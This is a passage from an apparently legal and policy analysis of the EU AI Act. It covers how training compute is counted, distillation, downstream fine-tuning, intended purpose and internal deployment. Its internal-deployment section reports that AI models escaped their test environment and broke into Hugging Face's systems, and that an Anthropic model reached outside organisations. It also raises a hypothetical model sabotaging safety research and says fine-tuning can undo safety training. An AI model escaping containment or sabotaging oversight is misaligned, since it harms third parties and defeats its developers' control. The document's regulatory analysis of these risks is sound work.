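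### How accurate the count has to be

Providers can choose to count operations from the model's design, as in the formula above, or to multiply four quantities: the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved on average. The last, called utilisation, is the hardest to determine. *EngGPT2* puts it at 21% for pre-training, 14% and 8% for two further training phases, and well below 10% for fine-tuning and other post-training. The Commission assumed 50% for two of its own reference models. At 50%, the model's pre-training alone would have come to about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, putting it over the threshold.

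The same problem appears in *Thomson* (2026), which applies the Commission's hardware method to two models. The estimate for the larger model is 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP using utilisation measured for each stage of training, about 2.2 times the estimate using a flat 30% assumption. Both estimates are far below 10^25 FLOP, but for a developer close to a threshold, the choice of assumption could determine which duties apply.

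The guidelines require an estimate that, in the provider's best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The margin does not change the threshold, which is fixed in the Act. But a provider whose true total was 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP could report 8 × 10^24 in good faith and still meet the accuracy requirement. The margin can also work against providers, since a provider that reports 1.2 × 10^25 has to notify the Commission even though its true total may be slightly below the threshold. The Commission justifies the margin on the grounds that providers often have to make the estimate before training ends, and it expects them to document their assumptions.

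The Commission also counts every operation equally, regardless of numerical precision, which is the number of digits the computer keeps for each value. Chips perform many more operations per second on less precise numbers, so developers increasingly train with them to save time and money. Developers cannot reduce their reported total by giving these operations less weight. As they move to lower precision, a given FLOP total gets cheaper, and companies with smaller budgets will be able to reach the threshold.

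Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that no existing regime has an independent technical means of verifying that reported compute is accurate, that developers have disclosed all relevant training runs, or that they have not used distillation to get around a threshold. The Commission can demand information and fine a company for failing to notify, so reporting a deliberately false figure is risky, but giving an optimistic utilisation estimate within the margin is much less so.

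### A student below the line and a parent above it

The exclusion for parent models matters most for dangerous capabilities. Suppose Arden's model, trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, has 250 billion parameters, and a rival company uses its answers to train a student model with 100 billion. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the parent uses about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per token. The rival generates 2 trillion tokens, discards half and trains the student from scratch on the other trillion.

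| Item | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the private data | 2 × 250 billion parameters × 2 trillion tokens | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| Training the student | 6 × 100 billion parameters × 1 trillion tokens | 0.6 × 10^24 |
| Student's cumulative total | | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| Total if the parent's training counted | | 5.16 × 10^25 |

The student reaches 16% of the systemic-risk threshold, although its parent is at five times the threshold. The student is above 10^23 FLOP, so the rival still has the ordinary duties for a general-purpose model. The rival must evaluate the student for large-scale risks only if the student in fact matches the most advanced models or the Commission designates it.

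How much of its parent model's ability a distilled model keeps varies from case to case. A 2025 Epoch AI analysis cites DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of its parent's capabilities with about 3% of the parent's compute. DistilBERT was a small model built for much simpler tasks than today's models handle, so the figure only shows that such a result is possible.

If Arden had released its weights and the rival had used them as the student's starting point, the rival would have to add Arden's 5 × 10^25 FLOP to its count, because the annex requires developers to include the training behind any existing weights they build in. Two students with similar abilities could thus have totals that differ by a factor of about 30, depending on whether they started from the parent's weights or were trained on its answers. A separate test, based on a third of the original model's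 compute, determines when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider.

There are good reasons for leaving out the parent's training. If it counted in full, a tiny model that runs on a phone would be presumed to pose systemic risk because it had learned from a large one, and its provider would have to prove otherwise. A rival that only has paid access to Arden's model also cannot know how much compute Arden used. Even the compute used to generate the data is hard for it to estimate, since it may not know the parent's size. But the exclusion benefits the company that distils whether the student nearly matches its parent or falls far short. When the student nearly matches, the public bears a risk that nobody had to assess.

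### When one company owns both models

If Arden makes the student itself, the compute total does not change, because the annex excludes the parent's training "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". But the student may be classified as having systemic risk for a different reason. In paragraph 23 of the guidelines, the Commission considers a model's lifecycle to start with its large pre-training run and treats any later development by the same provider as part of the same model. It lists distillation among the techniques that make it difficult to say where one model ends and another begins. If the student is a later stage of Arden's parent model, it shares the parent's classification regardless of its own 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

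Arden could object that the student model has its own lifecycle. The guidelines describe a large pre-training run as the foundational run that builds a model's general capabilities from a large amount of data. A student that starts with random weights and learns from a trillion tokens arguably goes through such a run. The April draft supported this argument with a sentence that classed models from separate large pre-training runs by the same company as distinct, but the Commission left it out of the final text.

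Arden's method will probably settle many cases. If Arden starts the student from the parent's weights, or shrinks the parent by deleting parameters, the student is clearly a later stage of the same model. The status of a student trained from scratch is doubtful, but paragraph 23 seems to favour counting it as part of the same model, because the Commission gives the difficulty created by distillation as one of its reasons for defining a model broadly.

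*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on DLA Piper's blog Technology's Legal Edge, goes further and advises that distilled versions of a model must take into account the FLOP used to create the original. As a counting rule, this contradicts the annex. It does describe the likely result when a provider distils its own model, but a company that relied on it after distilling another company's model might take on duties it does not have.

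If paragraph 23 covers Arden's student, Arden has to keep assessing that model's risks, while its rival could release an identical model without any such assessment. Arden would have less work than if it were starting fresh, since it has already evaluated the parent, but the rival would still have an advantage because Arden paid for the large training run.

### New York's distillation clause

New York's legislature tried to close this gap in 2025. Its original RAISE bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered models distilled from them if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million, a condition that excluded small experiments. The bill therefore took the original model into account without adding its compute to the distilled model's total.

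The clause would not have covered the student in the example, because its parent is below 10^26 FLOP and its own compute would cost about $1 million at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices. At those prices, the clause would have covered a student that used more than about 7 × 10^24 FLOP if its parent was above both limits. The amount of compute that $5 million buys has grown since, so the exempt students would have become more capable each year.

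The clause is probably not in the rewritten law, which follows California's SB 53, whose definition of a frontier model has no equivalent. SB 53 counts the compute used for fine-tuning and other material modifications that a developer applies to an earlier model, but a student model trained from scratch on another model's answers is not obviously a modification of that model.

### What the counts leave out

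When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99% of a model's training compute, so the total was a reasonable guide to the model's ability. In a 2025 analysis, Epoch AI and policy writers at Google DeepMind, a developer that these rules cover, argue that the total has become less informative because developers now get more of a model's ability from other sources.

Some of these sources use compute that the rules ignore. The EU deals with synthetic data better than the US executive order, which left it out. Generating data with a stronger model took about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget for Microsoft's phi-4. Under the EU's rules, that compute would count towards the 10^25 threshold if the data stayed private, but never towards the 10^23 threshold. Reward models are a clearer gap, because the annex expressly excludes the compute used to train them. That training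 can involve generating and scoring millions of answers, and OpenAI researchers credited reward models with part of the company's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The exclusion most benefits the developers that rely on reward models most.

Other sources of ability count toward the compute total but add too little to it for the ability they provide. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a model with additional training in reasoning. The score on a set of graduate-level science questions rose from 48% to 77%, and on a set of difficult mathematics problems from 50% to 95%. The extra training probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. A developer at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could add that much and remain below the EU's threshold. The comparison is imperfect because o1 may not have been built on GPT-4o, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and some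 of the gain came from letting the model compute for longer before answering. Training totals exclude that computation, as well as the search and coding tools that companies connect to a model.

Epoch AI still considered compute useful for deciding which models deserve scrutiny, but it argued that adjusting the threshold would probably not be enough. A lower threshold would compensate for pre-training that uses less compute, but it would do little about developers who get very different results from the same compute total, or about a student model whose main source of ability is missing from the count.

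The Commission can revise the counting rules more easily than the Act, because the guidelines are not binding and their annex says that the list of exclusions may change as technology evolves. So far there is no sign that the list has changed. The Commission approved the content in July 2025 and formally adopted the guidelines that November, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers* (2025). The official copy, on the page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), still carries the July date. The AI Office has since answered further questions about compute thresholds, but CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* mentions no change to the count. It also reports that the office has mostly relied on technical discussions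 with companies and expects to continue them. Officials and the companies that did the counting will therefore often settle disagreements over utilisation or distillation in private.

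## Who is responsible when another company modifies a model or builds it into a product?

One company might modify another developer's model by fine-tuning it on job applications, and a software company might then build the result into a program that ranks CVs. Under the AI Act, the fine-tuner's responsibility for the model depends mainly on how much computation it used. Responsibility for the program depends on the purpose its seller gives it, under rules that do not apply until December 2027.

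### The one-third rule

Recital 97 of the Act acknowledges that companies may fine-tune general-purpose models into new ones, but no article specifies who must then comply, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines address this gap by treating a downstream modifier as the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion for a significant change is that the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. Both figures include only computation that directly updates parameters, so compute used to generate private training data does not count toward the threshold.

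The Commission did not want everyone who fine-tunes a model to count as a provider. It borrowed an idea from EU product law, where important changes to a product's performance, purpose or type can make it a new product. It expects a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute to change the model enough that officials and companies building on it need new documentation. It also expects such a modification to use enough new data to justify a copyright policy and a data summary. For systemic-risk models, it adds that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk.

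The threshold is relative because training on a given amount of data takes more compute when the model has more parameters. A fixed threshold would cover the modifier of a large model for work that the modifier of a small model could do without crossing it.

A modifier that crosses the threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the data it added. If a modifier crosses the threshold for a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has the most advanced capabilities, so the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full systemic-risk duties.

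The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, which it calls "primarily forward-looking". For now, the rule's main effect is to clarify that most fine-tuners are not providers.

### How a developer's secrecy moves the line

Suppose a developer trained a systemic-risk model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and another company modifies it using 5 × 10^24 FLOP. If the modifier knows the original figure, the threshold for becoming the provider of the modified model is 10^25 FLOP. The modifier has used half of that, so it is not the provider and has no duties for the model.

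If the modifier does not know how much compute was used to train the original model and cannot estimate it, paragraph 64 of the guidelines substitutes a third of the systemic-risk threshold. The cutoff for the modifier then falls to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and it becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model. This happens only because the original developer did not disclose its compute figure, though the modifier's changes and their effect on the public are the same.

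| Original model | Modifier's line if it knows the original compute | Modifier's line if it neither knows nor can estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^25 FLOP, systemic-risk | 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 2 × 10^26 FLOP, systemic-risk | 6.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^24 FLOP, ordinary | 3.3 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| 10^24 FLOP, designated by the Commission as systemic-risk | 3.3 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

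A modifier that doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model usually faces a lower threshold for becoming responsible, and the gap grows with the size of that model. For a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is 20 times lower. In the last row, not knowing helps the modifier, because the Commission designated a model whose compute was far below the usual threshold for designation.

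The Commission needed a fallback because a modifier cannot calculate a third of an unknown number, and a low threshold is the cautious choice. But the developer that withholds the figure bears none of the burden. A modifier can protect itself by asking for the figure in its contract, estimating it with the Commission's counting methods, or keeping its own training below 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Renting chips for that much compute cost about $2.3 million at the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used, so the problem affects a few well-funded companies today, but it will reach smaller ones as chips get cheaper.

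### Dividing the work among several companies

The April 2025 draft of the guidelines had a second test for systemic risk. A modifier would also have become a systemic-risk provider if its compute, added to the original developer's, took the model over 10^25 FLOP for the first time. Philipp Hacker, a law professor, and Matthias Holweg, a professor of operations management, supported this test. They explain in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that it would have stopped companies from avoiding the systemic-risk duties by splitting a model's development between them.

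The Commission left the test out of its final rules on modifiers. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and an independent company adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.15 × 10^25, which would create a presumption of systemic risk if one company had done all the training. But the second company used less than a third of the original compute, so the compute criterion does not make it a provider, and the first company's own model is below the threshold. The Commission can designate a model as systemic-risk, but the resulting duties fall on a provider.

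Companies cannot simply arrange such a split. If the second company works on the first company's behalf, the Commission treats all the work as one provider developing one model, and the one-third allowance does not apply. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service and never holds the weights, the Commission decides case by case who made the modification, and it considers control over the weights an important factor. A developer that offers such a service may therefore remain responsible for its customers' modifications.

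### Small changes with large effects

The threshold of a third of the original compute is a reasonable guide to how much new ability a modifier has added, but a poor guide to whether the model is still safe. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and behave honestly, and later training can undo this even when the new data is harmless. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which a very small set of harmless examples badly weakened a model's safety. Screening the training data for harmful content would not catch this problem.

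*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) studied a related effect, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. It tested GPT-4o and 12 open models, and warns that organisations routinely fine-tune models without realising that they may have compromised safety. The problem also spreads when other organisations download a fine-tuned model and use it without repeating the original safety training. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) measured the decline in safety among small fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, but its sample favoured well-documented models, so it does not show how common the problem is across the site.

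The compute involved is tiny compared with the Commission's line. Fine-tuning a model with 250 billion parameters on a million tokens, about the length of several long novels, takes roughly 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP. If the original developer used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, as the hypothetical Arden did, the line is about 11 million times that amount. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that the most dangerous modifications, those that remove a model's safeguards, need so little compute that they fall below any significant modification threshold. It adds that the same problem affects closed models when the developer lets customers fine-tune them.

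Often, nobody has a duty under the model rules to check such a change. If the original is a systemic-risk model, its provider must keep assessing its risks. The Commission's reasoning about unforeseeable large modifications suggests it expects that provider to foresee smaller ones. But a provider that has released its weights cannot see what others do with them. If the original is an ordinary general-purpose model, neither company has to evaluate it for large-scale risks. Hacker and Holweg argue that if a company fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech, no one has to carry out the safety evaluations the Act normally requires unless the fine-tuner counts as a provider.

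In principle, the Commission's underlying test could cover this case, because a small modification can significantly change a model's systemic risk. But the compute criterion is the only indicator the Commission offers. For the definition of a general-purpose model, it expressly allows exceptions in both directions, but it wrote none for modifiers. A company below the compute threshold would have good reason to think it is safe from enforcement, although only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

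### Other ways to assign the risk

California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, assigned responsibility more clearly. A fine-tuner would have become a developer with its own duties if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model and spent more than $10 million on it. If the fine-tuner fell short of either threshold, the modified model would have counted as a "derivative" of the original, and the original developer would have had to address the risk of derivatives causing catastrophic harm.

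A fine-tuner could have checked from its own records whether the bill covered it, as long as it knew that the original was a covered model. The cost limit would have had no effect at first, because 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $21 million at Heim and Koessler's prices. As chips got cheaper, it would have exempted more fine-tuners. The bill would have put the most burden on developers that release their weights, because they would have had to plan for changes they could neither see nor prevent.

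Hacker and Holweg would place more responsibility on the modifier. They propose keeping the one-third threshold and adding a short, structured check of what could go wrong. A modifier whose check reveals a major new risk would become a provider, no matter how little compute it used. Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would normally pass, but fine-tuning on hate speech would not. The check would also cover changes that involve no training, such as a system prompt that tells the model to deceive people. They also considered treating every fine-tune as significant unless testing shows that the risks have not changed, but concluded that many small companies could not manage this.

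This proposal would catch the cases that matter most, but modifiers would lose the certainty that makes the compute threshold attractive. A careless company might do a poor check and conclude that it has no duties, and such a check would most easily pass the harmless-looking fine-tunes in the recent research. A narrower duty to rerun the original developer's safety tests after any fine-tuning would address that problem more directly. Complying might not reduce performance much. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* includes a case in which stopping training earlier kept the model aligned and still taught it the intended skill.

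Liability law covers some of the gap after harm occurs. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by December 2026, treats a company as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it. Hacker and Holweg want this to match the AI Act, so that a company that becomes a new provider under the Act also becomes a new manufacturer. If courts adopted that approach but kept the Commission's compute threshold, nearly all fine-tuners would avoid this liability too. The Commission's guidelines do not apply to liability, so courts can consider the effects of a change instead.

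The Directive covers only death, injury, damage to consumers' property and loss of their data. Victims of discrimination or defamation have to rely on other laws. Working out who is at fault may require testing the original and modified models side by side, which an injured person can rarely do alone.

### Products and their intended purpose

For high-risk AI systems, the proxy for risk is intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. An official can check the intended purpose by reading these documents, but the provider controls what they say.

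According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat a provider as intending high-risk uses if it presents a system as broadly applicable without excluding those uses. The seller of a general office chatbot therefore has a strong reason to write that customers must not use it for recruitment.

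If an employer uses the chatbot to rank applicants anyway, Article 25 transfers the provider's duties to the employer, because the employer has changed the system's purpose to a high-risk one. On Hacker and Holweg's strict reading, a personnel department becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it uses ChatGPT for initial screening of even a few candidates, whether or not staff check the results by hand. They think companies can easily avoid this if employees know which uses are high-risk. That has been less certain since July 2026, when the EU replaced the duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a duty to take measures that support their learning.

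The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, spells out that the old provider must give the new one documentation, a description of known limitations and access for testing. Authorities can fine it for failing to do so. A provider that has clearly ruled out high-risk uses owes no such help, so the same sentence in the chatbot's terms can keep the seller out of the high-risk rules and excuse it from helping an employer who ignores that ban. A seller that has forbidden a use should not have to support it, but a small employer may then have to assess a system it did not build and cannot inspect.

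The test for changes to a system that is already high-risk, unlike the test for changes to a model, does not depend on compute. A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A company that fine-tunes the model inside a CV-ranking system can therefore become the provider of the system without becoming the provider of the model.

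### Passing on the model duties by excluding the EU

A company can also become a model's provider without changing the model. Under paragraph 59 of the European Commission's guidelines, a customer that builds a model into a system and sells the system in the EU becomes the provider of both if the developer supplied the model outside the EU and has clearly and unequivocally excluded its use on the EU market.

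The recital that limits a modifier's duties to its own changes does not help this customer, because it has made no changes. It would have to document training it did not carry out and summarise data it may never have seen. If the model carries systemic risk, it would have to meet those duties too. This is lopsided compared with the one-third rule, under which a company that retrains a model with 30% of the original compute has no model duties. The Commission says it wants every general-purpose model used in the EU to comply with the Act, and in practice the rule on excluded models is likely to discourage companies from bringing them into the EU. The developer only has to state the exclusion clearly in its contract.

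The following table shows who holds each role in variations on the CV-ranking example, once the high-risk rules apply.

| Situation | Provider of the model | Provider of the high-risk system |
|---|---|---|
| A software company builds a CV ranker on Arden's unchanged model | Arden | The software company |
| It first fine-tunes the model with little compute | Arden for the original; nobody for the changes | The software company |
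| A reseller puts its own name on the CV ranker | Arden | The reseller, although a contract may allocate the duties differently |
| An employer ranks applicants with a chatbot whose terms forbid recruitment use | The developer of the chatbot's model | The employer |
| An employer does so with a chatbot sold for any purpose | The developer of the chatbot's model | The chatbot's seller, under the draft guidelines |
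| Arden has excluded the EU, and a foreign customer sells a CV ranker there | The customer | The customer |

### The 2026 postponement

The last column of the table does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules for uses such as recruitment from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products until August 2028. The postponement includes Article 25, which is in the same chapter of the Act. An employer that turns a chatbot into a recruitment tool today therefore does not become a provider, and the chatbot's seller does not have to help it under that article.

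The timetable for the duties on general-purpose models did not change. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine the developer of the model behind a CV ranker for inadequate documentation, while the company selling the ranker does not yet have to test it for bias under the Act. The model developer must tell the software company about the model's abilities and limits, but the software company does not yet have a high-risk duty to act on that information.

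Job applicants bear the remaining burden. They can still sue under discrimination law, and Hacker and Holweg note that a company can be liable under it without being at fault. But applicants first have to find out that software rejected them and why. Since August 2026, the Act has required chatbots to identify themselves, but this does little for applicants whose CVs are read by a program that never communicates with them.

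Some of this effect will outlast the postponement. The amended Article 111 exempts systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their design changes significantly. According to Recital 39 of the Digital Omnibus, a company that has lawfully sold one unit before that date can keep selling identical ones without new obligations. A company that launches a CV ranker in November 2027 could sell it for years without meeting the high-risk requirements, while a competitor that launches in January 2028 would have to meet them from the start. The exemption also gives companies a reason to avoid redesigning old systems, even when a redesign would make them fairer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

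EU lawmakers had practical reasons to wait. The technical standards for compliance and the national authorities that would supervise companies were both late, and lawmakers concluded that keeping the 2026 date risked a significant increase in costs. This is close to Kaplow's argument for rules, because the standard-setters work out how to comply once for every maker of CV rankers. Postponement also gives officials time to explain how responsibility is divided. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report by the think tank CERRE, the AI Office is preparing guidelines on duties along the value chain and on substantial modification.

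Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the Act from the companies' side. She considers its demands on high-risk systems excessive and the changes "more cosmetic than real", because the EU has delayed the rules without fixing them. In her view, system builders have more time but will face much the same burden when the delay ends.

The lack of standards justifies delaying the rules better than it justifies exempting existing systems. Once the standards exist, a company selling an old CV ranker could follow them as easily as a company selling a new one. The Commission had proposed tying the start of the rules to the availability of standards and guidance, but Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates that companies can plan around. If the standards are late again, companies will face the same uncertainty in December 2027 that lawmakers gave as their reason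 for waiting.

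## Do the rules reach a model that is used inside a company but never released?

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a company places a model on the EU market. But a developer can also use an unreleased model internally to write code, analyse data or help design the next model. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers this, and an incident in July 2026 made the disagreement a practical problem.

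### Why laws wait for release

Release is much easier to observe than risk. It usually happens in public on a known date, and officials can then learn about the model from users, researchers, journalists and competitors. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that internal use produces no such signals. Internal use may also have no clear starting date, since engineers can keep retraining a model and connecting it to other software without ever finishing a version.

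European product law also typically applies once a product is released. Kaminski (2026), a guide for American lawyers, says the Act is built on the EU's product safety regime, with later provisions on general-purpose AI that depart from it. Applying the rules only at sale makes sense for a toaster, because it cannot hurt a customer while it is still in the factory.

According to Kwon and Casper, AI laws adopted three assumptions from this kind of regulation: that development and use are separate periods, that risk comes from use by outsiders, and that duties should therefore start when a product enters the market. All three can fail for a frontier model. Employees may work with a version that lacks the refusals and filters customers get, and they may let it read the company's code, run programs or start training runs. If such a model gets onto the internet, it can harm people who have never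 been customers. The period before release can also be long. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI had internally for six months before the public did.

Lawmakers use earlier triggers in other industries. American nuclear inspectors work on site, and drug companies send the regulator their trial protocols before testing begins. Both arrangements need a regulator with the staff and legal powers to examine companies' internal work, while a release trigger lets officials wait until a company announces a model.

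### The provisions in the AI Act

Article 2(1) applies the Act to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market. For AI systems, it also covers "putting into service". The provisions that matter most for an in-house model are these:

| Provision | Content | Effect on an in-house model |
|---|---|---|
| Article 3(9) and (10) | Placing on the market means first supplying a model or system for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity | Leaves it out, on the ordinary meaning of "market" |
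| Article 3(11) | Putting into service includes supplying a system for the provider's own use in the EU | Can bring in an in-house system, but Article 2(1) does not use the term for general-purpose models |
| Article 2(6) | The Act does not apply to models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development | Leaves out purely scientific models |
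| Article 2(8) | The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model or system reaches the market or enters service | Leaves out tests before the first real use |
| Article 3(63) | The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market | Leaves out prototypes |

Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. However, the model duties do not apply if a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights.

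The European Commission's 2025 guidelines describe when this exemption does not apply. They treat a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A company that ranks job applicants in Paris with an unreleased model would therefore have the duties of a provider, while one that only uses it to summarise staff meetings probably would not. A model that writes most of the code for a paid service is harder to classify, because the guidelines do not explain whether "essential" means that the service could not exist without the model or only that it would be slower to build.

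The Commission expects the provider of a systemic-risk model to assess the model's risks from the start of the large pre-training run. A company that has not yet decided whether to release its model cannot be sure whether that duty already applies. If it later releases the model, it should have been assessing the risks all along, but it may have had no such duty if it never does.

### The arguments for and against coverage

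Opponents of coverage rely mainly on the Act's wording. Lawmakers used "putting into service" for AI systems but not for general-purpose models, and Article 3(63) excludes prototypes from the definition of a general-purpose model. *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a legal commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, concludes that the duties on documentation, testing, incident reporting and security all presuppose that a company has placed the model on the market, and calls this a structural gap in the Act. The guidelines cannot close the gap on their own because they are not binding.

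Pistillo, who works at the safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that the Act covers models used only in-house. He reasons that a model can do little useful work on its own, so a company connects it to tools, data and permissions. This makes an AI system, which the company puts into service when its staff start using it. Under Recital 97, the model inside then counts as placed on the market. He adds that any other reading would be odd, because the Act could apply to in-house systems built on weak, specialised models while exempting the strongest general models. He also considers a broader argument, that any business use of a model is use "on the market", but doubts it because it would remove most of the difference between "placing on the market" and "putting into service".

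If integration into a system were always enough to bring a model under the rules, the recital's exemption for internal processes would exempt almost nothing, because nearly every model that a company uses internally is part of some system. The recital also introduces that exemption with the words "in any case", which suggests that it applies to integrated models too. The Commission's position between the two extremes fits the text best. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues, more cautiously than Pistillo, that companies cannot assume a model is out of scope because it stays in-house. This narrower claim follows from the guidelines.

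Andrš considers the question especially important for AI systems that build their own successors, since these are often used internally. There is a good argument that this work meets the Commission's test of being essential to a product for third parties, because the next model is the product. A company could reply that it is doing scientific research, which Article 2(6) exempts. Pistillo answers that the exemption covers only models developed and used solely for science, and that Recital 25 treats product-oriented research differently. He borrows a distinction from the EU's chemicals regulation, which defines scientific research by small quantities (under one tonne a year) and controlled conditions. Training a model with a deliberate flaw in order to study the flaw would be science, while using a model to make the company's chips run more efficiently would be product development. This distinction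 is less helpful for a new training method, which may be a scientific finding until the company adopts it for its next product. Size is also a doubtful guide, as Pistillo acknowledges, because scientific research can be as large as the particle collider at CERN.

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, and the Act's provisions on own use refer to use in the EU. Pistillo thinks the Act could still apply if European staff use an in-house system or its output, but it is unclear how authorities will interpret the reference to use in the EU. If he is right, a company might reduce its duties by keeping its strongest model away from its European offices.

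### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI (2026) identified them as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it had never intended to release. OpenAI's August summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, attributes the incident primarily to the prototype. The table applies each reading of the Act to that prototype, assuming it took more than 10^25 FLOP to train.

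| Reading | Does the Act cover the prototype? | Duties for it |
|---|---|---|
| Only release counts | No | None |
| Commission guidelines | Only if OpenAI also used it for work that was essential to a product or service, or that affected people's rights in the EU | All systemic-risk duties |
| Integration is enough | Only if OpenAI had already put a system containing it into service in the EU, because Article 2(8) exempts earlier testing | All systemic-risk duties |

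If the Act covered the prototype, OpenAI had to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that training would cross the threshold. It also had the other systemic-risk duties throughout development, and these would have mattered well before July. According to Huxiu, outside safety experts found that OpenAI's team had noticed abnormal communications during testing in May and let training continue. A legal duty of continuous assessment would have applied then, but it might not have changed the decision, because OpenAI already had its own safety framework and oversight committee.

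The facts needed to choose between the answers are not public. OpenAI said it cut off research access to the prototype after the incident, so its researchers could presumably use the model before then, but it did not explain what for. If they only ran experiments and tests, the prototype probably falls outside the Act on every reading. Under the guidelines, that depends on the process the company uses the model for, and a test in isolation should affect no outsiders. Somebody could argue that the intrusion itself brought the prototype within scope by affecting people's rights, but then the duties meant to prevent accidents would start only after one had happened.

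The EU can reach the incident more easily because GPT-5.6 Sol was involved. If that model was on the EU market, its provider had to report serious incidents involving it, including those during internal tests, which the Commission counts as part of the model's lifecycle. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the intrusion was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The duty to report would be much less certain if the prototype alone had carried out the same intrusion.

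OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office. It filed no formal report on a separate security incident known as RubyGems, a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, which also notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it must be reported. The AI Office later asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about the Hugging Face intrusion and an incident in which an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. It had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. That report, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), presents it as an open question whether the Act covers models that escape testing.

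### California's law and OpenAI's request

SB 53 covers any company that trains a frontier model, whether or not it releases the model. Large developers must address catastrophic risk from internal use in their safety frameworks and in regular summaries to the state. These rules are clearer than the AI Act's, but Kwon and Casper found several weak points. One of the law's triggers is using a model "extensively" inside the company, but the law does not define the term. It also does not specify which changes to an in-house system require an update between summaries. The state receives the summaries without the underlying test data and has no independent way to check them. The audits that Illinois will require from 2027 may help with this last problem.

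Even so, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the intrusion, which fell short of the law's harm test. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the first major AI laboratory to call for changes. OpenAI proposed that the law cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and require developers to monitor them for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development, to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

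The monitoring proposal would deal directly with the Hugging Face case because it depends on what a model does, not on how much harm results. However, its definition of an incident is narrow and would exclude a model that sabotaged its developer's own safety research, because no third party's data would be at risk. The proposal would also still miss equally capable models below the compute threshold. OpenAI has its own interest in the change, since it is already rewriting its safety rules after the incident and a law would make its competitors bear similar costs. That interest does not make the proposal worse for the public, and *Trust but Verify* likewise concluded that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

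### Who gains and who loses

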